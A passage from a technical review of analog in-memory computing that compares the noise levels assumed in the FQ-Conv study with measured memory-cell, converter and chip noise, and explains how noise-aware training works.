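Verhoef and colleagues do not state whether they trained a separate network for each noise setting in the ternary experiment or tested one network at all five. Wang and colleagues show how much this can matter. They added Gaussian noise to the activations, in absolute units rather than steps, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against test noise from σ = 0.1 to σ = 3.0. They compared this with the area under an ideal curve, which uses a different network for each test level, trained at exactly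 the right noise for that level. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a ResNet-18 trained at σ = 0.1 reached 38% of the ideal area, and one trained at σ = 0.5 reached 59%. Varying the training noise from image to image raised the 59% to 87%.

If every row of the ternary experiment used the same noise level in training and testing, the accuracies after noise training correspond to this ideal curve. A real chip whose noise differs from the expected level would then do worse.

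It is unclear whether the noise tests used the networks with batch normalization or the fully quantized versions, in which an output quantizer replaces it. The keyword network reached 94.26% with batch normalization and 93.81% with the quantizer, while the image network reached 76.80% and 76.89%. The stated baselines of 94.3% and 76.8% match the versions with batch normalization. The keyword result under the lightest noise, also 94.3%, fits that version too, because the fully quantized network would have had to gain half a point from the noise.

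The choice of baseline hardly affects the recovered share at high noise, but it matters at low noise, where little accuracy is lost and the ratio is unstable. With 93.81% as the baseline, the keyword network's share would be 89% instead of 88% at 30% noise, and 127% instead of 75% at 10% noise.

Batch normalization also affects what a given level of MAC noise means. It multiplies each channel by its own factor before the next quantizer rounds the result, so one step of that quantizer corresponds to a different number of MAC units in each channel. Noise of "50% of a step" therefore has a different size depending on whether it enters before or after this scaling, and Verhoef and colleagues do not specify which.

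### An early test on ImageNet

In the same year, Rekhi and colleagues argued that earlier analog studies had focused on small networks and datasets, some of which need only two bits of precision. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and expressed analog error as an effective number of bits, for an ADC that reads eight products at a time. They reported the mean and standard deviation of each result over five passes through the test images.

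The network with 8-bit weights and activations had a clean accuracy of 78.1%. It needed 12.5 effective bits before the accuracy loss was indistinguishable from the variation between passes. A 6-bit version had a clean accuracy of 75.7% and stayed within one point of it at 11 bits. Weights and activations in this model lie between −1 and 1, so a sum of eight products can range from −8 to 8. Eleven bits divide this range into steps of 1/128. The requirement seems severe partly because most sums fall within a small part of the range.

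At 11 bits or fewer, retraining with the error present recovered up to half of the lost accuracy, equivalent to about half a bit of ADC resolution. Above 11 bits, retraining gave slightly lower accuracy than adding the error only at test time. Rekhi and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing from such small errors, while the additional training moves it away from a good solution.

ResNet-50 recovered half of its lost accuracy, while the ternary networks recovered 82% and 88% under the strongest noise, but from far larger losses of 42 and 56 points. At ten effective bits, ResNet-50 was still 3.5 points down after retraining, so it had probably lost around seven points before. The ternary image network recovered similar shares of its smaller losses, 53% of 3.0 points and 63% of 11.7 points.

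Batch normalization may have helped the networks in both studies recover accuracy. When Rekhi and colleagues froze the batch-normalization layers during retraining at ten bits, the remaining accuracy loss rose from 3.5 to 8.9 points. Freezing the final layer raised it to 7.7 points, while freezing the convolutional weights made no significant difference. A fully quantized network, which has only one learned scale per layer in place of batch normalization, might therefore recover less accuracy than the ternary results suggest.

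### Much lower limits for 8-bit networks

*ASiM* (Zhang, Ando and colleagues, 2024) simulates arrays that store weights in SRAM, the fast digital memory found in processors, and add charges on small capacitors instead of currents. Each SRAM cell stores one bit, so an 8-bit weight occupies eight columns. In the basic "bit-serial" scheme, an 8-bit activation enters one bit at a time. Each combination of a weight bit and an activation bit needs its own reading, so each sum takes 64 readings. In each reading, 256 rows contribute either 0 or 1, and an 8-bit ADC counts the ones. Digital logic then multiplies each count by the power of two for its pair of bits and adds the 64 results.

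The simulated noise is Gaussian and enters just before the ADC, with no separate noise on weights or activations. The tests covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. The second column of the table below shows results for a ResNet-18 trained without noise, and all the other networks were trained with noise.

| σ (% of an ADC step) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, trained without noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, ImageNet |
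|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42% | 92.08% | 65.51% | 95.22% | 68.19% |
| 6 | 93.42% | 92.08% | 65.51% | 95.22% | 68.19% |
| 13 | 93.42% | 92.06% | 65.48% | 93.70% | 38.91% |
| 19 | 93.20% | 92.00% | 62.51% | 10.10% | 0.11% |
| 26 | 92.34% | 91.84% | 3.76% | 10.00% | 0.11% |
| 32 | 88.68% | 91.35% | 0.15% | 10.00% | 0.10% |
| 38 | 82.19% | 90.71% | 0.12% | 9.97% | 0.09% |
| 45 | 69.53% | 89.25% | 0.11% | 10.02% | 0.10% |
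| 51 | 52.50% | 86.74% | 0.10% | 10.00% | 0.10% |

ResNet-18 stays above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the noise is below about 40% of a step. On ImageNet, the same type of network fails at a noise level somewhere between 19% and 26%. The transformer is at chance level on both datasets at 19% noise. Part of the difference may come from the training, because the harder cases tolerated less training noise. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a noise intensity of 100% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for ImageNet, and the transformer with 60% and 40% respectively.

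For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training with noise recovers (86.74 − 52.50) / (93.42 − 52.50), or 84%, of the accuracy lost at 51% noise, close to the shares for the ternary networks under their strongest noise. The share falls to 76% at 38% noise and 56% at 32%. At lower noise levels, training with noise reduces accuracy, by half a point at 26% noise and by 1.3 points with no noise.

The training noise was quite unlike the test noise. Training multiplied each output by 1 + η, where η is a Gaussian random number whose standard deviation is the noise intensity, whereas the test noise was added to each of the 64 readings. A large recovery therefore does not always require a close match between the two. This agrees with one pattern in the results of Wang and colleagues, whose networks covered a wider range of test noise when the fixed training noise was strong (85% of the reference area at σ = 1.9).

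### Why half a step does more damage in the 8-bit network

The ternary keyword network loses 1.2 points of accuracy when the MAC noise is 50% of a step, even with noise on its weights and activations too. An 8-bit ResNet-18 trained without noise loses 41 points on CIFAR-10 with ADC noise of 51%. Most of this difference disappears when the error is measured relative to the size of the signal.

In the example layer of the keyword network, half an output step was 3 units, or a tenth of the typical sum. In the bit-serial array, an error of one step in the reading for weight bit i and activation bit j changes the final sum by 2^(i+j) units, where bits count from 0 to 7. If all 64 readings have independent errors with a typical size of r steps, the error of the sum is

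r × √(Σ 4^(i+j)) = r × (4⁸ − 1) / 3 = 21,845 r units

If the 8-bit weights have a typical size of 30 and the activations 40, a sum of 256 products with random signs has a typical size of √256 × 30 × 40 = 19,200 units. Noise of 51% of an ADC step leaves an error of about 0.58 step in each rounded reading, and these errors combine to 12,700 units, or 66% of the typical sum. The strongest noise in the ternary experiment produced an error of 48% in the keyword example layer. Relative to the signal, half an ADC step in the 8-bit array may therefore be more noise than 150% of an output step in the ternary network, even when the ternary network's weight and activation noise is included. Both calculations use assumed sizes for weights and activations, so they explain little more than the order of magnitude.

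The reading that combines the two highest bits contributes a calculated 56% of the error variance, and the six most significant of the 64 readings together contribute 95%. Zhang and colleagues computed those six in digital logic and left the other 58 to the analog array. This brought ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 close to its clean accuracy at noise of 80% of a step.

These important readings also contain little signal. In a 6-bit ResNet-18, the counts for the highest activation bit were nearly always zero, and even the widest distribution covered only about 50 of the 256 possible counts, so most of the ADC's range went unused.

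Accuracy also drops suddenly because one ADC step equals one whole count, so noise changes a reading only when it exceeds half a step. The chance of this is practically zero at σ = 6%, about 0.01% at 13%, 0.9% at 19%, 5% at 26% and 33% at 51%. Accuracy at 6% noise is therefore identical to clean accuracy in every column. Whole-count errors also help explain why the transformer fails so early, since a single wrong count in the most significant reading shifts the sum by 16,384 units, almost as much as the typical sum.

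Designs that pack several activation bits into one reading lose this protection, because one ADC step spans several units. At 26% noise, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 86.2% with two bits per reading and 74.8% with four, compared with 91.8% in the bit-serial scheme. On ImageNet with two bits per reading, noise of only 6% lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 49.5%. Packing more bits into each reading saves energy by reducing the number of readings, but it requires circuits with less noise.

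A finer ADC has smaller steps, so the same noise voltage covers more of them. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) gives this sensitivity as one reason for not testing converters above ten bits. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly with noise when the ADC had more bits; a finer ADC makes errors more often, but each error is smaller.

### Four predictions for the same noise level

Published models predict very different accuracies even for the same network, array and noise percentage. Zhang and colleagues used four of them to predict the ImageNet accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on a bit-serial array with 256 rows, a 6-bit ADC and noise of 50% of a step. The predictions ranged from 0.10%, which is chance level, to 65.44%, almost the accuracy of the digital network.

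The highest figure came from a method that adds random noise to each layer's output at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. This method leaves out the step of shifting partial results, a step that magnifies errors in the most significant readings. The NeuroSim simulator, which matches the ADC's range to the smallest and largest results that occur, predicted 61.09%. A model by Saikia and colleagues, which also adapts the range, gave 40.82%. The lowest figure, 0.10%, came from CIMUFAS, which handles each pair of bits separately but uses Gaussian noise in place of an explicit ADC.

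Part of the disagreement comes from stating noise in ADC steps, which vary in size. If a 6-bit ADC covers all 256 possible counts, one step is four counts, so half a step of noise is two counts. If it covers only the 50 counts that occur, one step is about 0.8 count, and the same half step is about 0.4 count, or about a fifth of the physical noise.

ASiM assumes that the ADC covers the full range. With a 6-bit ADC, it predicts an accuracy of only 2.00% even without noise, because a count of one in an important reading rounds to zero. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an adjustable range needs complex circuits and makes the analog noise proportionally larger. However, Gonugondla and colleagues recommended clipping the range for such sums, so the 2.00% figure applies to a 6-bit ADC used at full range, not to every 6-bit ADC.

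Hardware measurements give ASiM some support. It predicted 91.84% accuracy for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on a chip from the same research group, and the measured accuracy was 91.70%. It also identified the ADC resolution at which the chip's accuracy began to fall. But the ResNet-18 was working almost as well as its digital version, so a more optimistic simulator might have predicted its accuracy equally well, and the close match does not test the predicted collapse on ImageNet.

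Simpler models can also be too pessimistic. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating rounding error as independent of the input and the signal before the ADC as Gaussian. The ideal signal takes only whole-number values, and according to the paper, modeling it as Gaussian makes the predictions too pessimistic. The error model of Rekhi and colleagues also assumed that errors do not depend on the data. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025) updates one of the optimistic simulators with more flexible noise models and support for vision transformers, so the 61.09% figure may not apply to the current version.

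The failure of the transformer at 19% noise also depends on the simulated hardware. Karfakis and Gupta simulated a similar transformer, ViT-B/16, on phase-change memory with programming, read and drift noise. With an 8-bit ADC, its accuracy was 44.4% without correction and 82.5% after corrections that required no retraining. With a 4-bit ADC, it was 4.0% and 80.2%. Their rule for setting the ADC range makes one step of the 4-bit converter about half the typical output, so its few levels cover the range where the results lie. The memory and noise sources differ from those in ASiM, so the noise limits can't be compared directly. But when Karfakis and Gupta halved the device noise, the uncorrected transformer came close to its floating-point accuracy, so here too a factor of two in noise separated a usable network from a failing one.

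## Which noise levels are plausible in analog hardware

Ternary weights stored in memory cells have an error of roughly 4% to 15% of a step. The middle noise settings used by Verhoef and colleagues are therefore realistic for weights, while the highest, 30%, looks pessimistic. MAC noise has no comparable range because designers can reduce converter noise by using more energy. The noise measured on one chip would be either 4% or 90% of a four-bit output step, depending on the range the steps cover.

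Verhoef and colleagues cite no measurement for these settings and give no physical reason for keeping MAC noise at five times the level of weight or activation noise. A designer can improve memory cells, DACs and ADCs separately, so the noise level for each needs its own check.

### Errors in memory cells

Phase-change memory (PCM) stores a value in a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous. A current pulse melts part of the material, and the size of the amorphous region it leaves sets the conductance. Joshi and colleagues programmed 10,000 cells to each of 11 conductance levels and measured them about 25 seconds later. The standard deviation was below 1.2 microsiemens at every level, with a median of 0.94. A ternary weight of +1 uses the full range of 25 microsiemens, so the median standard deviation is 3.8% of a step for ternary weights and 26% of a step for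 four-bit weights. Joshi and colleagues report that earlier PCM arrays had more than twice this error, which is about 10% of a ternary step or more.

This precision required a slow writing procedure. The chip reads each cell five times, compares the average with the target and applies a corrective pulse if the two differ by more than 0.25 microsiemens. It repeats this up to 55 times. At one microsecond per reading, the readings alone can take 275 microseconds per cell.

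If the final errors were spread evenly within the permitted ±0.25 microsiemens, their standard deviation would be 0.14 microsiemens, less than a sixth of the measured median. Most of the error must come from other sources, such as read noise or changes in the material after the last check. Joshi and colleagues treat programming error and read noise as a single error term, so one cannot tell from their 3.8% how much of the error would average out over repeated readings.

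Each cell in magnetic memory has only two states, so pairs of cells are a natural candidate for storing ternary weights. In spin-orbit-torque memory (SOT-MRAM), a cell conducts better when its two magnetic layers point the same way than when they point in opposite directions. *High-Accuracy, High-Performance In-Memory Computing* (Carletti, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of cells on 64 chips from one silicon wafer. Resistance varied by about 5% between devices, but by only about 0.1% between repeated writes to the same cell.

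The 5% becomes a larger share of a ternary step because an "off" cell still conducts. Its resistance is only 2.7 times that of an "on" cell, so its conductance is 37% of the "on" value. A weight of +1 is the difference between the two, and one step is therefore only 63% of the "on" conductance. A weight of 0 is the difference between two "off" cells. With independent errors of 5% per cell, the weight errors are:

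- for +1 and −1: √(5² + (0.37 × 5)²) / 0.63 = 8.5% of a step
- for 0: √2 × 0.37 × 5 / 0.63 = 4.2% of a step

Carletti and colleagues give a variation between devices of about 15% for the other nonvolatile memories in their comparison, including PCM and resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a value by forming or breaking a conductive filament in a thin oxide. If the "off" current is negligible, 15% per cell is 15% of a ternary step. With the low on/off ratio of SOT-MRAM, it would be 25% of a step. The large difference between the 15% variation and the 3.8% of Joshi and colleagues suggests that the chip and the writing procedure matter as much as the type of memory. The comparison does not include flash memory, whose noise profile Chen and colleagues use in *NANQ*.

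Arrays that store weights as SRAM bits and add charges on capacitors have the smallest weight errors, because the stored bit is exact and only the capacitor that carries the product varies. Murmann puts this variation at around 1% or less, even for capacitors below one femtofarad.

| Memory | Error per cell | Error of a ternary weight (% of a step) | Error of the largest four-bit weight (% of a step) |
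|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM bit with capacitor | about 1% | about 1 | – |
| PCM, written with checks | 0.94 of 25 microsiemens | 3.8 | 26 |
| SOT-MRAM, weight 0 | 5% | 4.2 | – |
| SOT-MRAM, weight ±1 | 5% | 8.5 | – |
| Other nonvolatile memories, including RRAM | about 15% | about 15 | about 105 |

The dashes mark cells that store one bit each, so a four-bit weight would need several of them.

### Imec's device requirements

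*FQ-Conv* comes from imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology. *Towards 10000TOPS/W DNN inference with analog in-memory computing* (Cosemans, Verhoef et al., 2019), published the same year and sharing six of its seven authors, presents a circuit blueprint with device requirements. The efficiency in the title, 10,000 trillion operations per second per watt, allows 0.1 femtojoules per operation, or 0.2 femtojoules per MAC, which counts as two operations.

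Caselli, Debacker and Boni (2022), in *Memory Devices and A/D Interfaces*, cite this blueprint for two requirements: a cell should carry less than one microampere or have a resistance above one megaohm. One reason for these limits is energy. In an example from Murmann, applying 0.5 volts across 10 kiloohms for 10 nanoseconds uses 250 femtojoules. At one megaohm, the same pulse uses 2.5 femtojoules, still about twelve times the budget.

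High cell resistance also limits IR drop, the voltage lost along the wires. If all 128 cells in a column are on and each wire segment between neighbouring cells has a resistance of one ohm, the cell farthest from the ADC loses 37% of its voltage at a cell conductance of 66 microsiemens, 5% at 6.6 microsiemens and 0.5% at 0.66 microsiemens. Carletti and colleagues simulated arrays with these three conductances. The cells they measured have a resistance of about 1.5 megaohms, which corresponds to 0.66 microsiemens.

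None of the four memories that Caselli and colleagues compare is ideal. RRAM varies a lot and its resistance is too low, at less than 0.1 megaohms. SOT-MRAM has a high enough resistance and varies little, but its on/off ratio is low. An SRAM cell with its own current source also varies little but is large. Memory made from indium-gallium-zinc-oxide transistors is small but varies a lot.

Limits on current and resistance can't justify the noise settings in *FQ-Conv*, because they don't limit noise. They do allow a rough check of thermal noise, which arises because the thermal motion of electrons makes the charge that flows through a resistor fluctuate. Relative to the signal, the fluctuation is √(2kT/E), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and E the energy of the pulse. At room temperature this is 0.2% for a pulse of 2.5 femtojoules and 0.6% for one of 0.2 femtojoules.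 Even at imec's energy target, thermal noise in the cells would therefore be below the lowest weight setting of 1%, and it is a smaller problem than differences between cells.

A single noise limit may be the wrong kind of requirement. Wu, Su, Rasch and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for Setting Device Specifications for Analog In-Memory Computing Inference*, studied how far PCM can deviate from ideal behavior before convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks lose accuracy. They found that the memory window (the usable range of conductance), read noise, programming error and drift depend so strongly on one another that chip makers have to specify them together. Several different sets of values gave similar accuracy. For example, doubling the memory window without increasing the noise halves the noise measured in steps, so a device with a wide window can tolerate larger errors in microsiemens.

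### Three sources of converter noise

Thermal noise also affects capacitors. When a switch disconnects a capacitor from a circuit, the random motion of electrons leaves a random voltage on it. This voltage, called kT/C noise, has a standard deviation of √(kT/C), where C is the capacitance. At room temperature, the standard deviation is 2 millivolts for one femtofarad, 0.2 millivolts for 100 femtofarads and 0.06 millivolts for one picofarad.

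Murmann assumes 0.5 femtofarads per cell and a supply of one volt. In a column of 256 cells that each contribute 0 or 1, the total capacitance is 128 femtofarads and the kT/C noise is 0.18 millivolts. Each additional 1 in the sum (one count) raises the voltage by 3.9 millivolts, so the noise is about 5% of a count. With 1,152 cells, the noise is 0.08 millivolts and a count is 0.87 millivolts, so the noise rises to 10% of a count.

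An ADC also contains at least one comparator, a circuit that detects whether a voltage is above or below a threshold. Noise in its transistors shifts that threshold slightly with each comparison. Murmann concludes from simulations that networks with binary weights and activations tolerate total noise of about one count, or 4 millivolts in a column of 256 cells, and considers noise this low easy to achieve. In a column of 1,152 cells, however, 4 millivolts would be 4.6 counts.

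Capacitor mismatch, the third source, is fixed at manufacturing. If each capacitor deviates by 1%, the error of the sum is 1% × √N counts, where N is the number of cells. This is 0.16 counts for 256 cells and 0.34 for 1,152, and it exceeds one count only in columns of more than 10,000 cells. Because the error depends on which capacitors are active, it behaves more like weight noise than MAC noise. Mismatch between the ADC's own capacitors is a separate problem that makes some of the ADC's steps wider than others.

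*FQ-Conv* expresses MAC noise in output steps, so comparing it with these figures requires converting counts to steps. With random binary inputs, a sum over 256 cells has a standard deviation of 8 counts. In the earlier example layer for the keyword network, one output step was a fifth of the typical sum. If the same ratio holds here, one step is 1.6 counts, and noise of one count is 62% of a step, slightly above the third noise setting in *FQ-Conv*.

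Activation noise is the easiest to avoid. Bit-serial arrays, for example, need no DAC. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an array that encodes activations as pulses of up to 127 nanoseconds in steps of one nanosecond. Noise of 10% of a step would be a timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds. In a DAC with steps of 0.1 volts, it would be 10 millivolts, which is fifty times the kT/C noise of a 100-femtofarad capacitor. Random activation noise of 20% or 30% of a step therefore seems unlikely in a well-designed chip. Voltage losses along the rows could produce errors of that size, but they depend on the inputs and are not random.

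### Output noise of a measured chip

Jia, Ozatay and colleagues (2021), in *A Programmable Neural-Network Inference Accelerator Based on Scalable In-Memory Computing*, measured the noise of a complete analog array. The array uses SRAM with capacitors and has 1,152 cells and an 8-bit ADC per column. The output noise, averaged over the range and over 256 columns, was 0.68 ADC steps. The nonlinearity, or the deviation of the ADC's output from a straight line, was below one step.

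The ADC has 256 levels for 1,152 possible counts, so one step is 4.5 counts and the noise is 3.1 counts. If the ADC's range equals the supply voltage of 0.8 volts, the noise is about 2 millivolts, far more than the 0.08 millivolts estimated above for kT/C noise in a column of this length. The noise therefore more likely comes from the comparator or other parts of the readout circuit.

This chip's noise, 68% of an output step, can't be compared directly with the 50% and 100% in the third and fourth settings of Verhoef and colleagues, because their output grid is much coarser. If 16 levels covered the chip's full range, each step would be 16 times as large, and the noise would be only 4% of it. But random binary inputs produce sums with a standard deviation of only 17 counts, so most of those 16 levels would go unused. If one output step were instead a fifth of the typical sum, as in the example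 layer, it would be 3.4 counts, and the noise would be 90% of a step. The same circuit therefore fits either the first setting or the fourth, depending on the step size.

Jia and colleagues conclude that rounding is the chip's main source of error, because the chip's signal-to-noise ratio matches that of a simulation that includes only rounding. This is hard to reconcile with the measured noise of 0.68 steps. Rounding has a standard deviation of 0.29 steps, so the measured noise has more than five times its variance and should reduce the 8-bit ADC's effective resolution by about 1.4 bits. The paper does not explain the difference. The match with the simulation may depend on the particular test vectors or precision settings.

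### What it costs to reduce noise

For a capacitor charged to a voltage V, kT/C noise relative to the signal is √(kT/C) / V, or √(kT/(CV²)). Charging the capacitor takes about CV² of energy. Halving the relative noise at the same voltage therefore takes four times the capacitance and four times the energy. The formula for resistive cells has the same form.

Averaging several readings or using several cells per weight reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many readings or cells. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues) reviews other methods, such as spreading the bits of a number over several cells, using error-correcting codes, and refining an approximate analog result digitally.

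The fourfold price applies only when thermal noise sets the limit. Murmann models the energy of one ADC conversion as

E = 100 fJ × B + 0.001 fJ × 4^B

where B is the effective number of bits and fJ stands for femtojoules. The second term represents thermal noise and grows fourfold with each bit, but it overtakes the first only at about ten bits. Murmann also estimates how many effective bits the ADC needs when it reads a column of 1,152 cells. This is about five more than the bit width of the weights and activations, because typical sums occupy only a small part of the ADC's range.

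| Bits of weights and activations | Effective bits needed | Energy per conversion | Energy increase if the noise is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.73 pJ | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 9.1 | 1.2 pJ | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 11.1 | 5.8 pJ | 3.4 times |
| 8 | 13.1 | 77 pJ | 4.0 times |

Jia and colleagues' chip used 19 picojoules for a sum of 1,152 products with four-bit weights and activations. Such a sum takes 16 readings, so each reading used about 1.2 picojoules, including the array's energy. The exact match with the second row is a coincidence, but it suggests that the model has the right order of magnitude.

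At the low bit widths of *FQ-Conv*, halving the converter noise may add as little as 20% to 80% to the energy of the ADC. Reducing the noise from 50% of a step (the third setting) to 5% (the first) requires 3.3 additional effective bits, which would take 100 times the energy if thermal noise were the only limit. In Murmann's model, starting from 9.1 effective bits, it takes about 26 times the energy.

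Estimates based on the capacitors' thermal noise are similar. Caselli and colleagues calculate that an array with 1,024 rows, a one-volt signal, two-bit weights and eight-bit activations needs an ADC step no larger than about 0.7 millivolts. Limiting thermal noise to 50% of that step takes only 34 femtofarads of capacitance, while limiting it to 5% takes 3.4 picofarads. With Murmann's 0.5 femtofarads per cell, the column has about 0.5 picofarads in total, so its noise is 13% of a step. Amplifying the signal before the ADC makes the step larger, but according to Murmann, an amplifier uses nearly as much power as an ADC with the same noise.

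The MAC noise level is therefore a design choice, and lowering it takes more energy. High and low levels can both be plausible, but neither is a property of analog hardware in general.

### Where the Gaussian model misdescribes hardware

The Gaussian errors in *FQ-Conv* have the same size for every weight, whereas in many devices errors grow with conductance. In SOT-MRAM, errors are twice as large for weights of ±1 as for weights of 0. For PCM, *Exploiting the state dependency of conductance variations in memristive devices* reports that errors depend strongly on the programmed state and uses this to choose the best way to divide a weight between several cells. Joshi and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier did better with the measured PCM errors than with a uniform error of 3.8%. They suggest that many of its weights had low conductance and therefore smaller errors.

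In the example layer with 90 nonzero weights out of 135, an error of 8.5% on every ternary weight changes the sum by 3.1 units. If the zero weights have an error of only 4.2%, the change is 2.7 units. A constant-variance model that takes its noise level from the nonzero weights would therefore somewhat overestimate the error in this layer. At higher bit widths, the difference depends more on how the weights are distributed.

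Time matters too. The conductance of a PCM cell falls after programming according to

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where the drift exponent ν is about 0.06 on average in the cells of Joshi and colleagues. Between 25 seconds and one day after programming, a cell loses 39% of its conductance. For a ternary weight of +1, this is an error of 39% of a step, more than the highest setting in *FQ-Conv*. Within about 1,000 seconds, when the average cell had lost 20%, their image classifier was guessing at random, because each layer passed a weaker signal to the next.

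Unlike Gaussian noise, drift is mostly common to all cells, so a single correction factor for the whole array removes most of the error. Differences in ν between cells remain. If ν had a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, weights of the same value would differ by about 8% after one day even if the average were corrected perfectly.

PCM noise also changes slowly, with most of its power at low frequencies. In the chip of Joshi and colleagues, the power falls with frequency f as 1/f^1.21. Readings taken in quick succession therefore have similar errors, and averaging four of them reduces the noise by less than half. A simulation can easily represent either a new random error for every multiplication or an error that never changes, but real read noise lies between these extremes.

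IR drop is deterministic, so the same weights and activations always produce the same voltage loss. The loss for one cell depends on which other cells are conducting, and when activations are pulses of different lengths, it also changes as the shorter pulses end. In the circuit simulations of Luquin and colleagues, with columns of 512 PCM cells, IR drop was the most important circuit error. They also modelled the voltage lost in the transistor that connects each cell, which makes large weights appear smaller than they are. Training with Gaussian noise made language networks more tolerant of read noise and ADC rounding but helped less against IR drop.

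Errors that many cells share don't average out as independent errors do. An ADC offset of half a step shifts every output of its column in the same direction. A fault in the reference voltage can affect a whole chip. The 5% variation that Carletti and colleagues measured includes differences between dies, so part of it is common to all cells on a chip, and the independent errors within one chip are probably smaller.

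Shared errors do more damage than independent noise if they are left uncorrected, but they are much easier to correct. *Variability-Aware Training and Self-Tuning of Highly Quantized DNNs for Analog PIM* simulated variation within and between chips and found accuracy losses of up to 54% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, even after variation-aware training. Adjusting the layers' outputs during use reduced the loss to below 10%. Luquin and colleagues plan a similar correction, a digital scale and offset for each column, which would compensate for differences between ADCs.

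Errors in real hardware include more outliers than Gaussian noise does. Joshi and colleagues' writing procedure failed to reach the target in 0.9% of the cells that were meant to conduct. In SOT-MRAM, a failed write leaves a cell in the wrong state and moves a ternary weight by a full step. If 2% of cells fail, about 4% of the weights are wrong, and the root mean square error over all weights is about 20% of a step. In simulations, Carletti and colleagues still saw no loss of accuracy at a 2% failure rate, but accuracy fell sharply at rates above 5% to 10%.

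Those simulations used binary activations and relatively wide networks, so they do not show that 20% is safe for the networks in *FQ-Conv*. A few wrong weights in a sum of many products have much the same effect as small errors in all the weights, but a single defective cell with three times the normal current can dominate a sum of only nine products.

### The five settings compared with hardware

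Even a detailed noise model based on a specific chip leaves some uncertainty. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced a published test of language models with PCM programming noise, their models scored higher than the published ones. To match the published scores, they had to increase the standard deviation of the noise by 10%. This lowered Phi-3-mini's score from 77.9% to 76.5% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 40.7% to 38.2%. Comparisons across different memories and converters are therefore only approximate.

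In the table below, all weight errors are for ternary weights. MAC noise figures use an output step equal to a fifth of the typical sum, unless marked as using a grid of 16 levels over the full range. Activation noise has no column because it depends mainly on how the chip encodes its inputs, and chips with one-bit digital inputs have practically none.

| σ on weights and activations | σ on MAC results | Memory cells with a similar weight error | Readout with similar MAC noise |
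|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | SRAM bits with capacitors (about 1%) | Chip of Jia and colleagues, 16 levels over the full range (4%) |
| 5% | 25% | PCM written with checks (3.8%); SOT-MRAM, weight 0 (4.2%) | No close match; possible with enough energy |
| 10% | 50% | SOT-MRAM, weight ±1 (8.5%); earlier PCM arrays (about 10% or more) | Binary column of 256 cells with noise of one count, Murmann's estimated tolerance (62%) |
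| 20% | 100% | RRAM and other nonvolatile memories (about 15%) | Chip of Jia and colleagues, step of a fifth of the typical sum (90%) |
| 30% | 150% | Cells with 15% variation and a low on/off ratio (25%, calculated) | No close match |

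## How training with noise works

Training with noise adds simulated hardware error to every forward pass. Weights that work only at their exact values then give poor results during training, so the updates move away from them. The procedure is a small extension of quantization-aware training, but the size of the noise must be chosen carefully. If it is fixed in absolute terms, training can make the noise harmless by enlarging the weights, which doesn't help on a real chip.

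### One training step

When noise is stated in quantization steps, each layer handles a batch of training examples as follows:

1. Round the stored weights and the incoming activations to their grids, using the current scales.
2. Compute the current step of each grid, e^s / n, and multiply it by the chosen noise level. Draw a new Gaussian number of this size for every weight and every activation, and add it to the rounded value.
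3. Multiply and add. Add another Gaussian number, scaled to the output step, to each sum, and then round the sum to the output grid.
4. After the last layer, compare the output with the correct answer and calculate gradients backwards, treating every rounding and every noise addition as the identity.
5. Apply the gradients to the stored full-precision weights and to the scales, and discard the noise.

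For example, a stored ternary weight of 0.31 with a scale of 0.5 rounds to 0.5. The step is also 0.5, so noise of 10% has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the sampled noise is +0.04, the forward pass uses 0.54. With a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the stored weight falls from 0.31 to 0.308. It still rounds to 0.5, but if most noisy passes lower it further, it will eventually fall below 0.25 and round to 0.

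Weight and activation noise should be added after their quantizers, because a memory cell or a DAC reproduces an already rounded value inexactly. MAC noise should be added before the output quantizer, because the ADC rounds a sum that is already noisy. Verhoef and colleagues do not spell out this order, but it affects the size of the error. If noise of 10% of a step were added before the weights were rounded, and the stored weights were spread evenly, about 8% of them would change by a full step and the rest would not change. The root mean square error would be 28% of a step instead of 10%.

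In *Noisy Machines*, Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020) round the weights before adding the noise, but model converters only through their limited number of bits. In *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) add noise after rounding the output. This fits their noise model, which comes from circuit simulations of the difference between the actual and ideal ADC output and so already includes the effect of rounding. At room temperature, this difference has a mean of −0.05 steps and a standard deviation of 0.87 steps.

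Drawing new noise for each batch also works for programming error, even though that error stays constant on any one chip, because each draw represents a different chip and the network has to work on all of them. When a filter slides across an image, the simulation should use the same draw at every position for programming error, but a new draw at each position for read noise.

### Gradients through a noisy layer

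When noise of a fixed size is added to a weight, the noisy weight w + ε changes by as much as w does, so its derivative with respect to w is exactly 1. If the noise instead multiplies the weight by 1 + η, the derivative is 1 + η, which averages 1. More detailed hardware models include rounding, voltage losses and other effects whose derivatives are hard to compute or don't exist. For such models, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compute each layer twice in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, once exactly and once in a hardware simulator. They add the difference to the exact result as a constant, so the next layer receives the noisy value while the gradient passes through the exact calculation.

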